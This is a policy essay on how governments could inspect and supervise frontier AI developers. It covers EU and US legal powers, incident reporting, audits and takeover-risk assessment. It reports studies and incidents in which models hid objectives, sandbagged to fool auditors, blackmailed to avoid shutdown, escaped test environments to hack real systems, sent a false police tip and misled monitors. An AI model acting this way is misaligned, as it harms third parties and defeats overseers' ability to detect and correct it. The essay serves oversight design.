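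An experiment at Anthropic supports giving inspectors more than the ability to query a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped, and the training data may have mattered more than the weights.

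Even with access to a model's weights, inspectors may not be able to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained some models to do this, and a second team could not reliably distinguish them from honest models. The deceptive models imitated weaker ones well enough to defeat black-box checks, and methods that examined the models' internals looked promising but were also open to deception. Retraining a deceptive model on a single correct example brought out its full ability, but the same retraining sometimes improved honest models too, so a better score afterward did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

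Black-box tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If examiners run 3,000 tests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use and the model cannot recognise them as tests. A company whose agents take a million actions a day could still see up to about 1,000 failures daily.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four assurance levels, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. An agency could use such a scale to require examiners to state what they were unable to see. For example, an examiner might report finding no dangerous hacking ability in three weeks of testing through the public interface, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the model is safe.

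### The EU AI Office's powers over models

The European Union has gone furthest in writing access into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the provider (the developer that puts the model on the market) may argue otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The second trigger matters because the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could pass 10^25 operations in under three days, then perform almost five times that number in the following two weeks.

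Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may demand the documents that providers have to keep and "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

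The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lets officials evaluating a model ask for its source code, its weights and the machines that host it. They may inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it, and their access can include everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which stops a provider from obstructing an evaluation by slowing access. An evaluation that needs 50,000 runs would take about a week through an interface that allows five a minute.

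The same rules let the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation is also an offence. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for such refusals, but Article 101, as adopted in 2024, applies the same 3% ceiling to them. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. For a laboratory funded by investors, with little revenue, it is €15 million, just over a tenth of the cost of one 10^26-operation training run. Such a laboratory might decide to pay the fine rather than give inspectors information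 or access.

### Entry to premises, and models that never go on sale

The implementing rules for models do not let officials enter a building. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, does provide for on-site inspections, but for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that these include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot and the model inside it therefore fall under different rules. Officials could visit a company to inspect the chatbot and would probably learn a good deal about the model.

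Geography limits the power to inspect more than the law's wording does. EU officials have no authority to enforce EU law in the United States without US consent, and most of the leading developers' staff and computers are there. Inspecting a sales office in Dublin would reveal little about a training run in Texas, so remote access to the model is the most important power for overseeing those companies.

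The largest gap in the EU AI Act is models used only inside a company. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A recital, part of the explanatory text that guides judges, also suggests that a model used for purely internal processes does not count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

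The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the office has the powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts disagree about models still in testing because the Act is product legislation designed around the moment of sale.

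Each position makes sense for some models. If a company eventually sells a model in Europe, the Commission can plausibly investigate how the company trained it. If the company never sells it, the Act's text gives officials little basis to investigate, and a model that only does AI research might also fall under the exemption for scientific research. An agency worried about takeover would most want to inspect that kind of model. An American statute could avoid the problem by giving inspectors access to any frontier model that a registered company has trained or is training, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

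### How the AI Office has used its powers

The office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but it still treats "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It expects to hold more of these dialogues and may use its formal powers when one is not enough. Models that were on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though developers will have replaced most of them by then.

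Dialogue lets a small office cover more companies, and engineers may speak more freely than lawyers would write. But the company decides how much to disclose, and outsiders can't tell whether anything has changed. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the EU had asked for months to see Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. A model can become outdated in that time. One remedy is to automatically turn any question still open after 30 days of dialogue into a formal request.

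Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that officials had asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Officials also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

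The requests followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests into real computer systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. Soares notes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

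On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The formal steps made public by early December were all requests for information. As far as outsiders can tell, the office has not yet used the employee-level access in the July rules. It would learn a lot by using that power once on a cooperative company before needing it against a hostile one.

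### When American officials need a warrant

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm had refused to let a workplace safety inspector into its working areas. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, even though a federal statute authorised the inspection.

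The Court made such warrants fairly easy to get. An agency can get one without suspecting the company of anything, by showing a judge that it chose the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as visiting every developer above a certain size. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so a surprise visit remains possible.

Companies in "closely regulated" industries have less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard. It set three conditions: the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion and makes clear to owners what to expect.

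Frontier AI would probably not qualify today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the hotel case, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. But in the mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court said that a long history of regulation could not be the only test, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. So a detailed AI statute might eventually meet the *Burger* conditions.

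Congress should not rely on judges treating AI as a closely regulated industry. A bill that provides for warrants based on a neutral inspection plan would survive even if they refused, and getting a warrant would delay inspectors by perhaps a day. Inspectors could still lawfully enter without a warrant in a true emergency or with the company's consent, which most businesses give.

Officials usually need only a subpoena to get documents and testimony. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a court will enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. A company can ask a judge to narrow the subpoena. If the company deletes its usage logs after 30 days and the court case lasts 60, the evidence will be gone. The statute should therefore make companies keep logs for at least a year and preserve everything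 relevant once a demand arrives.

Employees can usually decline to talk to inspectors, although knowingly lying to a federal official about something material is already a crime. A subpoena can compel testimony, but individuals, unlike corporations, may refuse to incriminate themselves. Inspectors should be able to interview staff without the company's lawyers in the room, because those lawyers represent the employer.

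### What existing US statutes allow

Until Congress creates an agency, officials have to use powers that it wrote for other purposes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys these powers and puts the Defense Production Act first. Section 705 of that Korean War law lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to support national defence, and also mentions sworn testimony and inspection of premises. The 2023 reporting order appears to have relied on this section. But the Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey particular industries, and critics disputed whether it could support continuing oversight of AI. The Act also needs periodic renewal, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

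The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

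Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might use its authority to track AI development but was unlikely to use it for licensing, and that still looks right. The FTC's best argument is that a company deceived customers by breaking its published safety promises. State laws that force developers to publish safety frameworks will give it more promises to check. But if a company doesn't release a model and says nothing about it, the FTC would have trouble showing that it misled any customers. A consumer protection subpoena also doesn't entitle officials to run experiments on a model, a power that only a new statute can clearly provide.

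### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers' objections to deep access are reasonable. An examiner who has read one company's training records could take a job with its rival. A spy who got into the agency's computers might obtain several companies' best models at once. Carelessly copying files to a portable drive could undo billions of dollars of security work.

American law already punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. An AI statute should specify who may see companies' trade secrets and for what purpose.

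The simplest way to protect model weights is to leave them where they are. Inspectors could bring their tests to the company and run them on its machines. Casper and colleagues suggested on-site examination as a way to combine deep access with security. Patent lawyers have used a similar method for years, reading a rival's source code on an offline computer in a locked room and taking away only a limited number of printed pages. To examine weights and training records, the agency would send only staff with security clearances, always in pairs, and would bar them from working for a frontier developer for a year or two after they leave the agency.

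A limit on outgoing data also makes it harder to remove a model. If the examination room can send out no more than one gigabyte a day, removing a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. But a gigabyte of text holds roughly 250 million words or word fragments, enough to help someone train an imitation on the model's answers. So inspectors should take out scores and short extracts instead of full transcripts.

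When inspectors examine a model on the company's premises, the company could cheat by loading a tamer version for the visit. Inspectors can check for this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if even one weight changes. They would calculate the hash on the test machine and on several machines of their choosing that staff use every day. Matching hashes show that the files are identical without revealing the weights. The agency would keep the hash, and the company would keep a sealed copy of the model for two years, so that either side could repeat a disputed test.

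Logging is the hardest detail to settle. The EU's rule on switching off logging keeps the company from seeing the tests, but the logs could also reveal theft by an inspector. It would be better to record everything the inspectors do and encrypt the record so that neither they nor the company can read it alone. If someone suspected a theft, they would open it together or on a judge's order.

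## Running inspections through the year

Legal access to a company helps only if officials use it often enough. Suppose an agency examines each developer for two weeks a year, on dates unrelated to the company's plans, and the developer's staff typically use a model for 90 days before a better one replaces it. The examination would have about a 28% chance of overlapping with a given model's 90 days, so more than two thirds of the models would be replaced without an inspector seeing them in use.

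In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of his 2025 paper, Peter Wills argues for continuing supervision. The law would require companies to submit to supervision before training a model above a computing threshold. Supervisors could obtain private information without opening a formal investigation, and would have discretion over how to respond. At first, they would mostly read reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay or change a deployment. Wills thinks this suits AI because the government can build expertise and get early warnings before it knows enough to write detailed rules.

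Supervision is also harder to game. A company can prepare for a fixed list of questions on a known date, but not for an official who asks to see last Tuesday's logs. Officials who stay with one company learn what is normal there, so they are more likely to notice when something changes. Supervision is expensive, and makes sense only where an accident could do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI probably meets both conditions, with perhaps half a dozen American companies near the frontier.

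Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Supervisors also depend on the company to sort and explain its own records, because no agency could read them all. But an inspector who comes once a year depends even more on what the company chooses to show.

### How bank and nuclear inspectors work

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest US bank groups. These teams spend most of their time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet people from board members down to specialists, and ask how they concluded that a decision was sound. They first judge whether the bank manages its own risks well, and look at the underlying data when an answer seems incomplete or the question is especially important.

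Watching banks one at a time did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, in which trouble spread from bank to bank. The Federal Reserve now also examines several banks on the same question and tests how each would cope with the same hypothetical recession.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two to a site. They have an office there, walk through the plant, watch safety tests and read the plant's records of faults. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to announce an inspector's arrival.

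Stationing inspectors at a plant does not guarantee that they will understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of steel lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant, but its own review found that it had failed to connect information it already had.

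Stationing an inspector on site would be less useful at an AI company than at a nuclear reactor. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, but a model may run in a data centre hundreds of miles from its developers and change within weeks. An inspector walking through the office would mostly see people at screens. Inspectors would learn more from remote access to the logs, though they should still visit to examine weights and talk to staff informally.

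Banking is the closer comparison, but bank supervisors have advantages that AI supervisors would lack. They can measure capital and losses in dollars, while there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. A bank's trading partners also keep their own records of each deal. If a bank is failing, regulators can close it over a weekend and repay insured depositors, but they can't recover every copy of a stolen model. AI supervisors would therefore have to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

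### One developer's year

The table shows how an agency might supervise a developer that plans one large training run and one major new internal model in a year.

| When | What officials do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Run software that checks a feed of figures from the company | Sudden changes, such as twice as many AI agents at work |
| Every month | Meet the heads of research, safety and security | Surprises and disagreements missing from the filings |
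| January, April, July, October | Read the quarterly filing and send questions | How much research AI systems do, and how much of it people check |
| March | Examine the plan for the training run | Expected abilities, security, and who can stop the run |
| June | Ask every developer the same question | A company out of line with the others |
| September | Examine the new model before wide internal use | Dangerous abilities, and errors in the March forecast |
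| Random dates | Arrive or log in without notice | Differences between daily practice and earlier demonstrations |
| December | Write to the board about unresolved findings | Whether directors know about them |

The daily feed can contain counts but no prompts or code. It might include the number of chips used for each purpose, the number of accounts that can switch off a model's safeguards, and any internet connection from a test machine that should have none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company could send the same alert to the agency. Officials also need meetings and visits, because the feed covers only the dangers that somebody thought to count.

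For the quarterly filings, the agency could borrow from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. The blueprint adapts the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every three months, each developer would disclose how far it had automated its AI research. It would also have to report any material change in that automation between filings within four business days of discovering it.

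ARI prefers figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of their output that people review. It would treat a company's own estimates, such as how many human researchers its agents are equivalent to, only as a supplement. The filing would also have to show that people can step in before an AI system's work is used in the next stage of research, and that they have the time and information to judge it. The filings would be confidential, and no company would face a penalty just for a truthful disclosure.

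Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a company's training software in one quarter and people review 400 of them, or 4%. In the next quarter, agents make 20,000 changes and people again review 400. The share reviewed has fallen to 2%, but the company can truthfully report in both quarters that people review the agents' work.

ARI would leave the details of its filings to later rules. Those rules should define a material change with numbers, because otherwise each company will decide for itself when to file. For example, a company might have to file when the share of AI work that people review halves, or when the share of research computing that agents control rises by 10 percentage points.

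In March, before a model exists, officials can ask the company to predict its abilities. Suppose the company expects the model to complete 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks and has promised extra security if it reaches 60%. In September the model completes 55%. This is still below the 60% threshold, but the company's forecast was 25 percentage points too low, so officials should not rely on its forecast for the next run.

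The June examination can show how one company differs from the others. If four developers require two people to approve any change to the monitoring of their agents and a fifth leaves the decision to one director, officials have found a weakness and four examples of how to fix it. A shared contractor can also create the same weakness at several companies.

Unannounced checks should be random in number as well as timing. If the agency always makes two a year, a company can relax after the second. An official could instead roll a die each month and visit whenever it shows a six. That also averages two visits a year, but the company never knows whether another is coming.

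### What counts as an incident

The state laws depend more on companies reporting their own accidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

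California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Officials would need much more to work out why it happened, including the logs and the model's written reasoning. The public will learn even less because, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the reports are exempt from public-records laws and the office will send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary once a year.

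Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", according to the law as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A company can therefore propose a slower timetable.

The definition of an incident is a bigger problem than the deadlines. Like New York's law, SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the state said the event did not meet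 the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The legislature seems to have had released products in mind. In findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it said that incident reports "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence", but the hack happened during testing. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

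In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues say California must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to decide early how officials will sort the reports. A broad definition of "incident" would make sorting essential, because agents try to get around minor obstacles all the time. Developers could report immediately whenever a model enters an outside system or defeats a security control, and send monthly totals of failed attempts.

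Aviation has a precedent for collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. In return, they can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. An AI agency could offer similar protection to companies that promptly report a failure that harmed nobody.

### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

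Anthropic has published enough dates to show what different reporting rules would have achieved.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a hacking test |
| April | The earliest of three more incidents in which Claude models break into outside systems |
| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police |
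| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face hack |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | It notifies the affected organisations |
| July 30 | It publishes an account |
| August | It finds the January incident while collecting records for METR |
| September 9 | It discloses the January incident and revises its explanation |
| October 7 | It tells the Philadelphia police about the tip |
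| October 9 | It publishes a report on the tip and other unintended actions |

The four break-ins happened in tests built by an outside contractor, in which models were told to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were also told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

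Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

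The false tip came from a different kind of exercise, in which Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later.

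| Rule | What an agency would probably have learned about the break-ins | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as written | Nothing, since nobody died or was injured | Never |
| SB 53's 15 days, if break-ins counted | The three found in July | By August 8 |
| New York's 72 hours, if break-ins counted | The three found in July | By July 27 |
| A live alert when a sealed test reaches the internet | The January break-in, as it began | January |
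| An unannounced check of test machines | The open connection, even if no model had used it | The day of the check |

Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved at most 12 days, while the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Both deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. An inspector could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to load an ordinary website from a test machine. But neither this check nor the live alert would have caught the false tip, because the model that sent it was supposed to be online.

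Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents by the following day. An agency could make such searches routine. Whenever one developer reported a new kind of failure, every other developer would have two weeks to search its records for the same kind and file the result, even if it found nothing.

How a company searches also matters. The three incidents found in July involved six test runs out of 141,006, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic used AI agents for its first search and still missed the January case. In September, Anthropic described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them and Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

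Officials will therefore need AI to read the records, but they should choose it carefully. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because they accepted its written claims that it was in a simulation. The agency should run a second search with a different company's model, and hide a few known incidents in the records to see whether either search finds them.

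Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agency that had closed the case in July would have recorded the wrong cause. It should ask for a second report after 60 days and keep the case open until its own staff have examined the logs.

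Anthropic deserves some credit, since the law probably did not require it to disclose any of this. It also gave METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company briefed the White House on cases involving government websites and notified each agency.

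### Government inspectors or private auditors

Many legislators want to give part of this work to private firms. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with the first due in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws. California has passed one law setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a register of AI auditors. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended making independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and deployment.

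At the federal level, the draft SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators, while the White House wants developers to hire outside auditors by December 31.

An annual auditor can use 12 months of records to check whether a company followed its own safety policy. But a yearly visit would miss many models while they were in use, as the earlier calculation showed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) believes auditing should become deeper and more continuous. Its founder, Miles Brundage, led the work on the four assurance levels described earlier. He and his colleagues proposed the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

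Under ARI's blueprint, an auditor can check whether a developer follows its safety policy, but only the government may decide whether the policy is good enough. Government examiners would do all the work at first. If enough qualified firms appeared, each developer would later be examined by two of them, one it chose and one the government assigned. If the chosen firm found three problems and the assigned firm found 11, the regulator would have good reason to investigate the chosen firm as well as the developer.

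A regulator that delegates too much can miss dangerous design changes, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees perform safety checks on its behalf, and Boeing paid and managed the people who did this for the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing changed a piece of flight-control software so that it could push the aircraft's nose down much harder than the company had first told the FAA. Key FAA officials did not know about the change. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

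House investigators later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work said they perceived undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA had estimated that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

Independent AI auditors would be less exposed to this pressure than Boeing's employees, but under most plans the developer would still choose and pay them. ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of an audit firm's income that can come from one developer. Neither measure solves the other problem at Boeing, where the product changed after officials had reviewed it. A developer should have to tell its auditor and the agency whenever it gives a model new tools, weaker safeguards or much more computing power.

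Outside testers also bring risks. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in environments that a private contractor had built, and the agent that created a fake user on a public site was taking part in a UK government test. The agency should inspect the testers' computers as well as the developers'.

Private firms can do much of the routine checking if government staff repeat some of it. If officials redid one audit in five, chosen at random, a firm that missed a serious problem in each of ten audits would have an 89% chance of being caught. The agency should itself carry out the examinations before a training run and before internal use, because those are the points at which it might have to stop a company.

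### Signs that inspections are failing

Late reports are the easiest sign to measure, provided officials track the time from an event to its discovery separately from the time between discovery and the report. Anthropic published its July account six days after finding the three incidents, but the oldest dated from April. If companies report faster each year but still take months to discover incidents, the deadlines are working but the monitoring still isn't catching incidents promptly.

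The agency can look for prepared demonstrations by comparing the results of announced and unannounced checks. If a developer passes 19 of 20 security checks when it expects them and 12 of 20 when it doesn't, the second figure is closer to its normal practice. Officials should also be suspicious if the same two engineers answer every question or if every demonstration runs on a machine that nobody else uses. The alleged dummy servers in the chip-smuggling case were an extreme example of a prepared demonstration.

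An agency is at fault if it doesn't read the filings it receives. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by an investment office in London, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the office had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The examiners received routine reports of breaches but did not investigate them before the press revealed the trades.

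An AI agency could record how many filings lead its officials to ask a question, and how quickly they ask it. If 40 filings in a row produce no questions, either the filings are unusually clear or officials aren't reading them closely. An internal auditor can test which is true by arranging with a company to put two contradictory figures in its next filing, then counting the days until an official asks about them.

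## Judging whether a system could contribute to a takeover

Examiners have to say whether a model could contribute to a takeover. No single test measures that, but they can break the question into parts and test most of them. METR did so in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that might deliberately cause harm inside a developer, and groups its findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity". An agency that also worries about takeover by people would also need to examine who can direct the system.

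| Question | What examiners can test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What can the system do? | Hacking, long unaided work, AI research, persuasion | An ability the testers failed to bring out |
| What does it tend to do? | Its behaviour in staged temptations and in logs of real work | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| What can it reach? | Permissions, network connections, spending limits | Access it could gain by hacking |
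| Who could direct it? | Who can change its instructions or remove its refusals | A loyalty that somebody secretly trained into it |

If a model is too weak to do serious harm, the other three questions matter much less. Once it is strong enough, examiners have to rely on evidence about its tendencies, its access and the people around it, which is harder to collect and easier to misread.

### What the system can do

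The clearest recent measurement of hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

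AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
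| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-staffed bank. They are more relevant to what a developer's own staff could do, since staff may have versions without safeguards, and to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

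Results on real software and hardware are less dramatic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

METR measures how well a model handles long tasks unaided by estimating its time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In January 2026 a researcher at METR warned that people often mistake the time horizon for the time a model can work alone. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. By June, METR was reporting that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, in tasks that would take people weeks.

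Reliability matters as much as task length. A ten-step plan has about a 0.1% chance of working if each step succeeds half the time, and about a 60% chance if each step succeeds 95% of the time. Examiners should also check whether an agent notices its mistakes and can try again, since repeated attempts make an unreliable agent much more capable.

Automated AI research can make the other test results out of date. If a model helps build a stronger successor within weeks, last quarter's hacking score no longer describes the company's strongest model.

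Examiners can use volunteers to test how persuasive a system is. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models less accurate. But a takeover might depend on persuading one engineer over several months, and no ethical experiment can fully reproduce that.

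### What it tends to do, and what it can reach

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies in fictional scenarios where they could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone, and many did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added cases in which newer models, working as agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Such case studies show that a model can behave badly, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging if the improvement wasn't simply due to Astra recognising more of the tests.

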